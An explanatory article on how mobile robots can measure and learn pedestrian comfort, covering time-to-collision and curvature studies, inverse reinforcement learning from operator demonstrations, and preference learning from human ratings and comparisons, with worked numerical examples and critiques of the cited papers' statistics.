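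Ordinary time to collision cannot distinguish the two corridor passes, since neither leads to contact. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) uses a variant called projected time to collision, which Jafari and Liu had earlier applied to e-scooters. It is the current distance between robot and person divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking, so it is finite whenever the two are getting closer, even if they will miss each other.

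Suppose that the two pass on parallel straight lines a distance y apart, with a closing speed v. When they still have x metres to go before they are level, the distance between them is √(x² + y²), and it shrinks at a rate of v·x / √(x² + y²). The projected time to collision is then

T = (x² + y²) / (v·x).

T is smallest when x equals y, where T = 2y/v. Doubling the speed therefore halves the minimum, as does halving the passing distance.

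In the corridor example, the centres of the robot and the person are 0.95 metres apart during the fast pass and 1.65 metres apart during the slow one. The minimum time is 0.95 seconds for the fast pass and 6.6 seconds for the slow one.

### Curvature and predictability

Curvature is how sharply a path bends, or one divided by the radius of the turn. Greenberg, González-Bravo and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Mobile Robot Passing-Motion Path Curvature on Human Affective States*, studied it in a virtual hallway. According to Jafari and colleagues, people there preferred moderate curves to very gentle or very sharp ones. Even a slight drift may affect comfort. In a study by Neggers and colleagues, a control fault made an industrial robot veer about 15 centimetres to its left on each run, and people rated it lower when it passed on the side where the drift brought it closer to them. When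 it overtook them, the average ratings were 4.21 on that side and 4.89 on the other. Dutch traffic rules have drivers overtake on the left, which could also explain this difference, but not the smaller one when robot and person met head-on.

Curved paths can make a robot harder to predict. In *Comfortable crossing strategies for robots*, people whose path crossed a robot's were most comfortable when it kept straight on or stopped, and less comfortable when it changed direction. The researchers concluded that predictability affected comfort more than distance did. In *Unpredictable Robot Movements Lead to Human Discomfort*, van der Hoeven reports that a virtual-reality study at Toyohashi University of Technology found longer-lasting discomfort and arousal when a robot moved unpredictably. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper found that workers in a large warehouse cared most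 about how the robots moved, including whether they moved consistently.

People can also find a robot hard to predict because they cannot see it. Neggers and colleagues suggest that this is why people were less comfortable when the robot overtook them (4.55) than when it came towards them (5.51). These averages exaggerate the difference, since the robot overtook only at the two highest speeds, but overtaking also scored lower when speeds were equal.

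However, a robot in a corridor cannot always keep going straight. *Look Further* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ten people met a delivery robot head-on in a residential building. They felt less safe when it moved aside abruptly at 2 or 4 metres, and they generally gave their lowest ratings when it stopped. The designers chose to have the robot move aside from 8 metres away. Stopping was popular in the crossing experiment, perhaps because it cleared the person's way, but a robot that stops in the middle of a corridor is still an obstacle.

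Research on robot arms distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what people expect once they know the goal, and legible if they can tell the goal early from the movement itself. An arm that reaches for one of two neighbouring cups moves predictably if it goes straight there. If it first swings wide of the other cup, its path is longer, but people can tell sooner which cup it will take. Moving aside at 8 metres is also legible, because the robot leaves its direct path early enough for the person to see which side it will take. People crossing a robot's path don't need this signal if the robot keeps straight on, so a swerve only adds uncertainty.

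### The hallway trials of Jafari, Nguyen and Liu

Few experiments have compared these features using the same encounters. Jafari and colleagues did so with 32 volunteers, 22 men and 10 women with an average age of 26, who walked towards a wheeled robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. An operator steered the robot around them by remote control, but the volunteers believed it was driving itself. Half of them met it five times at 1.4 metres per second, and the other half five times at 2.8 metres per second. After each pass they rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The researchers discarded two trials, which left 158.

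They then calculated the distance correlation between comfort and each of six features. This statistic measures how strongly two quantities are related, even if the relationship is curved, and is 0 if they are unrelated. The "distance" in its name does not mean physical distance. The p-value is the share of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data that gave a correlation at least as strong.

| Feature | Distance correlation | p |
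|---|---|---|
| Minimum projected time to collision | 0.269 | 0.002 |
| Minimum distance | 0.219 | < 0.011 |
| Robot speed | 0.214 | < 0.001 |
| Distance at minimum time to collision | 0.196 | 0.033 |
| Lateral distance | 0.167 | 0.132 |
| Maximum curvature | 0.107 | 0.732 |

Time to collision had the strongest correlation with comfort, at 0.269, while lateral distance and curvature had no significant relationship with it. Average comfort peaked at a lateral distance of 0.75 to 1 metre and at a turning radius of about a metre, but chance could have produced both peaks. All the correlations were fairly weak, and even the 0.269 overstates the relationship, because in small samples this statistic is above zero even for unrelated quantities. For curvature, almost three quarters of the random reshufflings of the data produced a value at least as high as the observed 0.107.

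Time to collision may also have come first only because it combines two of the other features. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026), a second paper that apparently uses the same remote-controlled trials, gives average minimum distances of 0.95 metres for the slow robot and 1.02 metres for the fast one. If people walked at 1.2 metres per second, the formula 2y/v predicts minimum times of 0.73 and 0.51 seconds, close to the measured averages of 0.71 and 0.53. When the second paper analyses the two speeds separately, time to collision is significantly related to comfort at the lower speed (0.33) but not at the higher one, where the researchers had expected the stronger relationship.

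Comfort averaged 4.04 with the slow robot and 3.56 with the fast one. Each person experienced only one speed, so this compares two groups of sixteen people, and a few nervous volunteers in one group could account for much of the difference. Five ratings from one person also tend to be similar, so if the permutation test treated all 158 ratings as independent, the p-values are too low.

The ratings also converged over the five passes. Average comfort fell from 4.25 to 3.81 with the slow robot and rose from 3.44 to 3.81 with the fast one, so the average across both groups was flat. Jafari and colleagues found no significant trend in either group and concluded that people had not adapted to the experiment. With so few people, the convergence may be chance, but it could also mean that people get used to a fast robot within minutes.

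### Can motion alone predict comfort?

Jafari and colleagues combined all six features into a predictor of comfort. They divided each feature into ranges and gave each range 0, 1 or 2 points according to how comfortable people had been in it. They predicted that a pass would be comfortable if its points totaled at least 4. They then compared these predictions with people's ratings in the 145 trials with complete data, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as comfortable.

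| | Person uncomfortable | Person comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted uncomfortable | 32 | 31 |
| Predicted comfortable | 18 | 64 |

The predictor was right in 96 of the 145 trials (66.2%). Always answering "comfortable" would have been right in 95 (65.5%). Of the study's two simpler predictors, the one based on minimum distance was right in 56.6% of trials and the one based on time to collision in 49.7%.

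The comparison is a little unfair to the combined predictor, because a rule that always predicts comfort never detects an uncomfortable person, whereas the predictor detected 32 of the 50. Jafari and colleagues emphasise its odds ratio of 3.67, which is the odds that a person was comfortable when the predictor predicted comfort (64 to 18) divided by the same odds when it predicted discomfort (31 to 32). Its predictions of comfort were right 78% of the time, but its predictions of discomfort were right only 51% of the time. A robot that avoided every trajectory labelled uncomfortable would therefore make about half of its detours for people who would have been comfortable without them.

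The paper also appears to have swapped precision and recall for all three predictors. For the combined predictor, precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) should be 64 of 82, or 0.78, and recall (the share of comfortable people whom the predictor identifies) should be 64 of 95, or 0.67. The paper also gives this predictor a specificity of 0.51, although it detected 32 of the 50 uncomfortable people, or 0.64. Because of these errors, the paper concludes that all three predictors find most of the comfortable people but are poor at identifying the uncomfortable ones. In fact, the predictor based on time to collision found only 32 of the 95 comfortable people but 40 of the 50 uncomfortable ones.

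A more serious problem is that the researchers tested the predictor on the same data they had used to build it, as they acknowledge. They used the ratings to choose a threshold and the points for each of 23 ranges, so some of the predictor's success must come from chance patterns in those ratings. For example, curvature could contribute up to 2 points even though it had no detectable relationship with comfort. The predictor would probably do worse on new people, and it beat always answering "comfortable" by only one trial on the original data.

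The second paper gives another reason to doubt that these features are enough. The 32 volunteers also met the robot while it was driving itself, and one of its two programs slowed it down as the projected time to collision got shorter. Among the people who met both this program and the slow remote-controlled robot, the minimum time to collision averaged 0.94 seconds with the program and 0.71 seconds under remote control, and the minimum distances were similar. People preferred the remote-controlled robot, although its shorter time to collision should have made it less comfortable. The middle half of their ratings lay between 4 and 5 for remote control and between 3 and 4 for the program, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

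People also rated the remote-controlled robot as smoother, with a median of 5 against 4. Jafari and colleagues think this may explain the preference, but they do not know which features make a motion seem smooth. People may have called a pass smooth partly because they liked it. One clear difference is that the remote-controlled robot never changed speed, which would also have made it easier to predict. Extreme values such as minimum distance don't capture this because they describe only one instant. Features calculated over the whole pass, such as changes in speed or how early the robot turns aside, might do better.

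Ratings also depend on the person. Some of the volunteers consistently rated similar passes higher than others did, and no measurement of the robot can explain that difference. Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, therefore tried to predict people's opinions of a robot from their non-verbal behaviour during encounters in virtual reality.

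Motion features are more useful for comparing trajectories than for predicting how a particular person will feel. In the corridor, the slow, wide pass is better than the fast, narrow one on distance, speed and time to collision, and the experiments support choosing it for most people. The experiments give less reason to drive as slowly as 0.5 metres per second. With the full gap, people might be just as comfortable at 0.8, and the robot would cover the six metres in 7.5 seconds instead of 12.

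## How can a robot learn comfort from demonstrations?

The experiments on motion features suggest that a robot should pass people slowly and leave them room, but they don't show how many seconds of delivery time an extra 10 centimetres of distance is worth. Engineers can guess how much weight to give each factor, or someone can drive the robot past people by remote control and a program can estimate the weights from the recordings.

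### From copying to inferring

The most direct way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, in which a program learns which command the operator gave for each set of sensor readings and gives the same command when similar readings occur. This can work with fairly little data, but small errors add up. If the robot drifts 20 centimetres closer to the person than the operator ever drove it, it has no example to follow, and its next command may take it closer still.

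Inverse reinforcement learning infers the aims behind a demonstrator's commands by finding a reward under which the observed behaviour is likely. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers supply the reward and a program searches for behaviour that earns a lot of it. A robot with an inferred reward can plan its own trajectory in a corridor of a different width, or past a person who stands somewhere new.

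Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave each possible trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z.

Here f(ξ) lists the trajectory's features, w lists their weights, and the score w · f(ξ) is the weighted sum of the features. Z is the sum of exp(w · f(ξ)) over all the trajectories the demonstrator could have chosen, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal scores are equally likely, and one extra point makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. The method therefore allows for demonstrators who sometimes choose a trajectory with a lower score.

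Many probability distributions can reproduce the average features of the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly, because it adds no preferences beyond matching those averages. For trajectories without random disturbances, this distribution has the exponential form above.

To find the weights, a program starts from a guess and repeats one step:

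new w = old w + η · (average features in the demonstrations − average features the model expects),

where η is the step size. If the operator left wider gaps than the model expects, the weight on the gap goes up. The weights stop changing when the two averages match.

The researchers tested the method on over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips kept out of the training data, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

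### One update in the corridor

Suppose an operator steers the delivery robot past the person by the wall ten times, each time choosing either the fast pass or the slow one. The operator chooses the slow pass eight times. The features are the gap and the speed, and both weights start at zero, so the model initially assigns each pass a probability of one half.

| | Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
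| Fast pass | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Slow pass | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Average in the demonstrations | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Average the model expects | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Difference | +0.21 | −0.45 |

With a step size of 1, the new weights are 0.21 for the gap and −0.45 for the speed. The slow pass now scores 0.21 × 1.1 − 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.01, and the fast pass scores 0.21 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 2, or about −0.82. The model's probability for the slow pass rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.82)), or about 69%. Further updates bring the weights to about 0.35 and −0.76, which raises the probability to the 80% in the demonstrations.

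### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Those final weights look like a finding about what the operator values, but many other pairs fit equally well. The model gives the slow pass a probability of 80% whenever

0.7 · (weight on gap) − 1.5 · (weight on speed) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

Other weights also satisfy this equation, such as 1.98 on the gap and 0 on speed, 0 on the gap and −0.92 on speed, or even 4 on the gap and +0.94 on speed, which rewards moving fast. The program arrived at 0.35 and −0.76 only because it started from zero and measured the gap in metres. If it had measured the gap in centimetres, the same procedure, with smaller steps, would have put almost all the importance on the gap.

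The choice between these rewards matters when the robot has other options. Suppose it can pass wide at 2 metres per second or narrowly at 0.5. It has an 80% chance of choosing the wide, fast pass under the reward based only on the gap, but a 20% chance under the one based only on speed.

Demonstrations in which the operator could vary gap and speed separately would remove this ambiguity, but not others. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a person's exact weights an ill-posed problem, since any behaviour is optimal under a reward of zero everywhere. Their method guarantees that a robot that matches the demonstrator's average features will earn as much of the demonstrator's true reward as the demonstrator did, whatever the true weights are, provided that reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. This is enough for a robot that only has to imitate, but not for researchers who want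 to infer comfort from the weights.

Comfort is also only one of the operator's reasons for driving a certain way. An operator who drives at 0.8 metres per second may be trading the person's comfort against delivery time, and the weight on speed combines the two. An operator who keeps close to the opposite wall may be giving the person room, or may just be used to driving on that side. The weights also depend on how consistent the operator is. If the operator had made the slow pass 16 times out of 17, the weights would have been twice as large, though the cause might be a steadier hand on the joystick rather than more concern for the person.

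### Do people want what they demonstrate?

Even a perfectly recovered reward would describe what the demonstrator does, and people may not like it when a robot does the same to them. Automated cars are convenient for testing this because the demonstrator can later ride as a passenger.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a second session, the students rode through parts of the route in four automated cars. One replayed the student's own driving, one replayed another participant's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that students would not recognise their own driving. They scored each drive's defensiveness using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

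On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012, though the test apparently treated several answers from each student as independent). The preference was significant in only two of the four tasks. In one of the others, where many students had left large gaps themselves, the average favourite was more aggressive than their own driving.

Most of them still believed they were choosing their own style. On each task, 80 to 93% gave their highest rating to the car they thought drove most like them, but 46 to 67% failed to identify the car that actually did. One student, riding in a replay of their own driving, felt it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably". So asking people to describe how they drive would not have corrected the demonstrations, though their descriptions might have come closer to what they wanted.

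Later studies mostly had similar results. In a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people (reported by Insurance Journal, 2021), most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle et al., 2024) used a simulator that moves with the virtual car, unlike the earlier experiment. The 32 people who completed the study rated ride comfort at 8.40 out of 10 for a passive steering style, 7.92 for a car that kept to the middle of its lane, 7.06 for a replay of their own steering and 5.80 for a sporty style. However, the replay in clear weather came from each person's first drive on that road, so they may have disliked their unpractised steering rather than their own style.

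In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to imitate each person's speed, following distance and lane changes, instead of replaying their recorded driving. They then made the imitation more cautious or more aggressive. The 24 participants differed in their preferences. More than a quarter preferred the cautious version to the close imitation, but more than a fifth preferred the aggressive one, and 37.5% found the aggressive version more comfortable. Making every demonstration more cautious would have been wrong for the participants who favoured the aggressive version.

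In Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 people drove on a simulated motorway and then adjusted an automated car until they found its driving comfortable. The automated car ended up driving more slowly and smoothly than they had, closer to the middle of the lane and further from the car in front. Some of this may reflect the car's controller rather than anyone's preference, since people could not adjust how well it kept to the middle. The researchers conclude that preferences were often "inversely related" to people's own driving. If they standardised the manual and automated drives together, a general shift towards caution would be enough to produce that pattern, even if the fastest drivers still chose the fastest settings.

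These studies all concern passengers. With a delivery robot, the operator and the person by the wall are usually different people, so the demonstrations reflect the operator's guess about what the other person will accept.

### Good and bad examples in a lift

Operators can show a robot what to avoid as well as what to do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications*, used both kinds of example to teach a robot to board a lift with people. An operator drove a simulated robot by keyboard and recorded about 730 good and 170 bad demonstrations for a lift where people boarded on the right, and about 660 good and 190 bad ones for a lift where they boarded on the left.

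The program turns these examples into a reward for each combination of sensor readings and command. A good example raises the reward of similar combinations and a bad one lowers it. The program rewards whatever the operator did often, whereas the maximum-entropy method works out which aims would explain a whole trajectory. In a simpler test, where the robot could pass a standing person on either side, the reward learned from good examples alone favoured the right because the operator had gone that way more often. How often an operator chooses a route is weak evidence of how comfortable it is for the person.

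Kim and colleagues then add two hand-written rules:

score = a · learned reward + b · progress to the goal + c · clearance from obstacles.

As the robot approaches its goal, *a* falls from 2 to 0 and *b* rises from 0 to 2, while *c* stays at 1. Ten times a second, the robot simulates 120 combinations of speed and turning rate over the next three seconds and carries out the one with the highest score. A neural network then learns to reproduce these choices from laser-scanner readings alone, so the robot no longer has to simulate each option as it drives.

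The clearance rule is a soft objective, although the researchers call the commands "explicitly safe by design". The rule averages the distance to the nearest obstacle over ten simulated moments and takes the hyperbolic tangent, which keeps the result below 1. A movement that stays a metre from everyone for nine moments and touches someone at the tenth averages 0.9 metres and scores 0.72, while one that stays half a metre away throughout scores 0.46. The clearance rule by itself would therefore give the higher score to the movement with the contact, and the robot would depend on the other two terms to reject it.

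In simulation, the full method nearly always succeeded. The table shows success rates over 500 trials for each arrangement, with two people boarding and one getting out.

| Method | People board on the right | People board on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Without the clearance rule | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| Without the learned reward | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| Controller with control barrier functions | 72.8% | 71.4% |
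| Reinforcement learning with predicted intentions | 78.6% | 64.8% |

Removing the learned reward hurt performance more than removing the clearance rule, so the demonstrations helped the robot get through the doorway. But the demonstrations came from the same two arrangements as the tests, and the simulated people followed a simple model of attraction and repulsion. The researchers also tested a real robot boarding a lift with human participants, but they report no measurements from those trials.

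### Ranking the alternatives to an expert's choice

A demonstration normally shows one command at each moment, but not how good the alternatives were. For *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge the alternatives in recordings of people driving robots around a university campus by remote control. For about 107,000 frames, annotators looked at the robot's camera view and answered five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in immediate danger or behaving poorly. The researchers added about 33,000 frames, largely from runs they had cut short before a collision or other unsafe behaviour.

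For each frame, the program generates 25 commands around the operator's by combining five speeds with five turning rates. It scores each speed v in proportion to exp(−|v − v*| / τ), where v* is the operator's speed, and scores turning rates the same way. The annotator's answers set τ, which determines how steeply the scores fall away from the operator's command. If the annotator reported danger, the program replaces the operator's command with a corrective one, typically slower and with a sharp turn. It then ranks all 25 commands, always putting the operator's command or its replacement first.

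A neural network learns to give each command a reward s from the camera image, so that these rankings become likely under the Plackett–Luce model. This extends models of pairwise choice to longer lists:

P(ranking) = the product over each place j of exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k) over places k = j and below).

For example, commands with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 appear in that order with a probability of 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%. The first factor is the chance that the command with reward 2 ranks above both others, and the second is the chance that the command with reward 1 ranks above the one with reward 0.

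Seneviratne and colleagues tested the reward on a wheeled robot in three places, with ten trials per method in each. They used the reward to train a navigation program and also added it to a conventional planner. They measured the success rate and the Fréchet distance between the robot's path and one that a human operator had driven. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two walkers, one following each path, if neither went backwards. The table gives the success rate, followed by the Fréchet distance in metres.

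| Method | Outdoor crossing | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO reward, trained program | 80%, 1.14 | 90%, 0.76 | 80%, 1.26 |
| HALO reward, conventional planner | 70%, 0.89 | 70%, 1.57 | 40%, 4.18 |
| Hand-written reward, trained program | 50%, 3.67 | 10%, 3.85 | 0%, 5.32 |
| Conventional planner with laser scanner | 80%, 1.68 | 100%, 0.68 | 0%, 6.78 |

The learned reward did far better than the hand-written one in the same kind of program. Its advantage over the conventional planner came mainly from the hallway, where the laser scanner failed to detect the glass. With ten trials each, the difference between 90% and 100% on the pavement is one run. The robot sometimes steered around an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of the camera's view, so the learned reward could not be the only protection against collisions.

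### Whose comfort did they measure?

Neither group measured the comfort of the people the robot encountered. Both reported success and path length. Kim and colleagues also reported travel time, and Seneviratne and colleagues reported similarity to a human operator. Their annotators mostly judged what the robot could do, and did so from the robot's point of view.

Scoring a robot by its similarity to a human operator can favour the less comfortable behaviour. On the dark pavement, the planner with the HALO reward kept well away from pedestrians, while the trained program passed closer to them. The trained program counted as more human-like because its path had the lower Fréchet distance from the operator's, 0.76 metres against 1.57. If the pedestrians preferred more room, this measure ranked the two methods in the wrong order. Fréchet distance also ignores speed, so a robot that followed the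 operator's path exactly at three times the speed would score a perfect zero, though its speed could make people much less comfortable.

Researchers could instead let the person by the wall give the demonstration. As in the study by Shah and colleagues, the person would adjust the robot's speed and distance while experiencing the result. The demonstrations would then come from the person whose comfort the robot is meant to learn. However, people feel safer around a robot they control, so they might choose a faster or closer pass than they would accept from a robot that drove itself.

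## How can a robot learn comfort from ratings and comparisons?

The person by the wall can also teach the delivery robot by watching it drive past on its own, then scoring the pass or saying which of two passes felt better. Ratings and comparisons avoid the problem that people feel safer around a robot they control. In simulation, researchers can also include frightening passes that no careful operator would demonstrate.

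### Ratings and comparisons

To rate a trajectory, a person watches or experiences it once and gives it a number. The rater has to decide what a 6 out of 10 means and keep that meaning the same from the first trajectory to the hundredth. Someone who gives an early trajectory a 9 has little room left to rate later ones higher.

A comparison needs no rating scale, but the rater has to sit through two trajectories and remember the first while judging the second. Wang, Wang and Min (2022) chose comparisons in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* because earlier research had found them much easier for people than ratings.

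Each comparison also provides less information than a rating. If a person rates consistently, 20 ratings are enough to rank 20 trajectories, which gives the order of all 190 pairs. A single comparison gives the order of one pair, and it doesn't record whether the rater hated the other trajectory or barely noticed a difference. But comparisons from different people are easier to combine, because a strict rater may give a 5 to a trajectory that a generous rater gives an 8, even when both prefer it to the alternative.

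### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, a program needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Here r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives to trajectories A and B. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. The Plackett–Luce model, which Seneviratne and colleagues used to learn from rankings of 25 commands, reduces to this formula when there are only two options.

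The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves it at 0.69, so the scores have no natural zero. They can therefore be used to identify the better of two passes, but not to determine whether either is comfortable. Engineers can also ask people to compare settings of a safety filter instead of trajectories.

To fit the reward model, a program looks for scores that make people's choices likely. For each comparison it computes a loss, −ln P(the choice the person made), and it adjusts the model to reduce the total. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if they chose B. The adjustment is larger after a choice to which the model gave a low probability. With a step size of 1, a choice of A raises A's score and lowers B's by 0.31 each, while a choice of B lowers A's score and raises B's by 0.69 each.

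In practice, the program adjusts feature weights or neural network parameters rather than the scores directly, so an answer about one pair also changes the scores of similar trajectories that nobody has judged.

If seven out of ten people choose A over B, the loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This difference could arise because everyone slightly prefers A and sometimes picks B, or because seven people always prefer A and three always prefer B. A single reward model can't distinguish these cases, although in the second one the robot would be wrong about the same three people every time.

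### Choosing the next question

Each comparison takes up a rater's time, so a program can choose the pairs expected to be most informative, which is called active learning. Many programs pick the pair with the most uncertain outcome, meaning the one where the predicted probability that the rater prefers the first option is closest to 50%.

The corridor example shows why this can help. A reward based only on the gap and one based only on speed fitted the operator's demonstrations equally well. Suppose the program assigns the two rewards equal probability. Another question comparing the slow, wide pass with the fast, narrow one would not change those probabilities, because both rewards give the slow pass an 80% chance of being chosen.

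The program could instead ask the person to compare a wide, fast pass with a narrow, slow one. The gap reward predicts an 80% chance that the person will choose the wide, fast pass and the speed reward predicts 20%, so the average prediction is 50%. If the person does choose it, the gap reward becomes four times as likely as the speed reward.

But a prediction of 50% can also mean that the two passes are equally good. If both rewards predict 50%, the answer cannot help the program choose between them. The program can avoid such questions by fitting several reward models to the same answers and choosing pairs for which their predictions differ.

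### Comparisons by roboticists

Wang and colleagues applied active preference learning to robots in crowds, which they believed no one had done before. Earlier programs learned from a hand-written reward that gave 1 point for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision and a small penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of someone. Robots could score well on such rewards while moving in ways people disliked, such as repeatedly turning 180 degrees to avoid a collision.

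Their method, FAPL, needs reasonable trajectories to compare, and an untrained robot mostly moves at random. The researchers therefore let a simulated robot explore for 3,000 episodes, rewarding it for reaching situations unlike those it had already met. They also produced 500 demonstrations by steering the robot with a keyboard. The raters judged these in the same way as the robot's own attempts, so a clumsy demonstration could lose a comparison.

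Ten students and professionals in robotics then made 1,500 comparisons between segments of about 15 seconds. At normal speed, the segments take 12.5 hours to watch, or 75 minutes per rater. The reward model scores each moment of a segment, and the sum of these scores goes into the Bradley–Terry formula. The robot then trained on this reward by reinforcement learning.

The table shows results from 500 simulated tests with 15 pedestrians. CADRL, SARL and RGL are earlier programs that learned from the hand-written reward.

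| Method | Time to goal (s) | Share of time within 0.3 m of a person |
|---|---|---|
| FAPL | 34.1 | 4.8% |
| FAPL without exploration and demonstrations | 31.9 | 6.1% |
| SARL | 38.7 | 25.1% |
| CADRL | 41.3 | 43.5% |
| RGL | 32.7 | 47.4% |

The robots trained on human comparisons kept their distance far better. However, the hand-written reward penalised only distances below 0.2 metres, while the test counted everything below 0.3, so the older programs were not trained to avoid distances between 0.2 and 0.3 metres. Both versions of FAPL chose their questions actively, so the results don't show how much active selection helped.

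Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distance alone cannot measure comfort. They had ten people, with an average age of 22, walk around a real robot running FAPL, its reduced version or SARL. Participants did not know which one. Those who spent more than two seconds within 0.6 metres of the robot rated FAPL the most comfortable, while the others gave all three programs middling scores. One person liked that FAPL turned aside early to make room, and another said that SARL's sudden stops made them nervous.

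The researchers report no significance test for these ratings. Grouping participants by distance also complicates the comparison, because a program that leaves people more room will have fewer of them in the close group.

### A learned score for whole trajectories

Designers also need to compare finished navigation programs. *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* (2025) analysed 85 papers from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that researchers have not agreed on a standard way to do this. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) tried to learn a standard metric from human ratings.

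The dataset started with 182 real and 4,245 simulated trajectories. Of the real ones, 109 came from a furnished room at Aston University with one to six people in it, and 73 came from an existing dataset. Removing some or all of the walls from the scenes expanded the total to 7,472 trajectories. In all of them, the robot drove indoors to a target at no more than 2 metres per second.

Participants watched videos of the trajectories, each with a randomly chosen description of the robot's task, such as delivering fragile objects in a hospital. They rated each trajectory on a slider from 0 ("extremely bad") through 0.5 (fair) to 1 ("extremely good"). The scores therefore reflect how good a trajectory was overall for its task, so a comfortable but slow one could score badly. The robot also never passed the participants in person, and watching it on video may have affected their answers.

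The team trained a recurrent neural network to predict the scores. It processes a trajectory one moment at a time and keeps a summary of the earlier moments. Its inputs at each moment are the robot's position and speed, the distances to the nearest person, object and wall, any collisions, the shortest time to collision, and how direct the route has been so far.

The network also receives ten numbers that describe the task. Claude, Anthropic's language model, provided these numbers rather than the raters. Given the task description, Claude scored the task from 0 to 100 on factors such as urgency, risk, the distance the robot should keep from people, and how justified bumping into a human would be. If Claude gives two tasks the same ten numbers, the network cannot distinguish them, even if people would.

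To see what the network had learned, the team used it to score 101 simulated trajectories past people, at several speeds and for several tasks. When the robot was looking for a fire extinguisher, the slowest speed, 0.2 metres per second, scored close to zero on every route. When it was carrying samples of a deadly virus, the network penalised the highest speed more heavily and gave lower scores to routes close to people. These results are plausible, but they don't show how accurate the scores are, because nobody rated the 101 trajectories.

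### What the errors suggest about disagreement

On trajectories not used in training, the network's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.162 on average. For comparison, if ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25.

The network did much better on 15 control trajectories that every participant had to rate. The team had left these out of the training data, and the predictions differed from the raters' average scores by only 0.066. An average is easier to predict than a single opinion, because individual differences partly cancel out. For the same set of trajectories,

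squared error against individual ratings = squared error against the average + variance of the raters around the average.

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.0477 for individual ratings and 0.0062 for the control averages. If the control trajectories are typical of the rest, the variance among raters is about 0.0415, giving a standard deviation of 0.20, or a fifth of the scale. About 87% of the squared error would then come from differences between raters and inconsistency within each rater, which a better network could not remove. This estimate is rough because the 15 control trajectories may be easier or harder to judge than the others.

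With a standard deviation of 0.20, single ratings can rank two motions in the wrong order. Suppose people on average give the slow corridor pass 0.7 and the fast one 0.5. If one randomly chosen person rates the slow pass and another rates the fast one, the fast pass will get the higher score about a quarter of the time. The network learned mostly from single ratings because the team had more trajectories than ratings.

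### Whose ratings did the researchers remove?

The true disagreement is probably larger, because the researchers had already removed the raters who differed most from the group. The original 49 participants rated 6,481 trajectories. Of these participants, 34 answered all the control questions, and a further selection left 22, whose ratings of 4,402 trajectories became the final dataset.

The selection used a measure of agreement called quadratic weighted kappa. For two sets of scores, it is

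κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired scores) / (mean squared difference expected if the scores were paired at random).

Identical scores give an agreement score of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The survey showed five of the control trajectories twice so the team could measure each person's self-agreement. They averaged the control scores of everyone whose self-agreement was above 0.4. Then they removed anyone whose self-agreement was below 0.1 or whose agreement with that average was below 0.2.

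It makes sense to remove people who contradict themselves, since they may have been moving the slider at random. But Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues acknowledge that with only five repeated questions, small changes in someone's answers can have a large effect, so they set the threshold for self-agreement very low.

Removing people who disagree with the group is harder to justify for a model of comfort. Suppose five control trajectories have average scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a strict rater gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The rater ranks the trajectories in the same order as the group, but the procedure would remove the rater because their kappa is only 0.19. In pairwise comparisons, their answers would have matched the group's every time.

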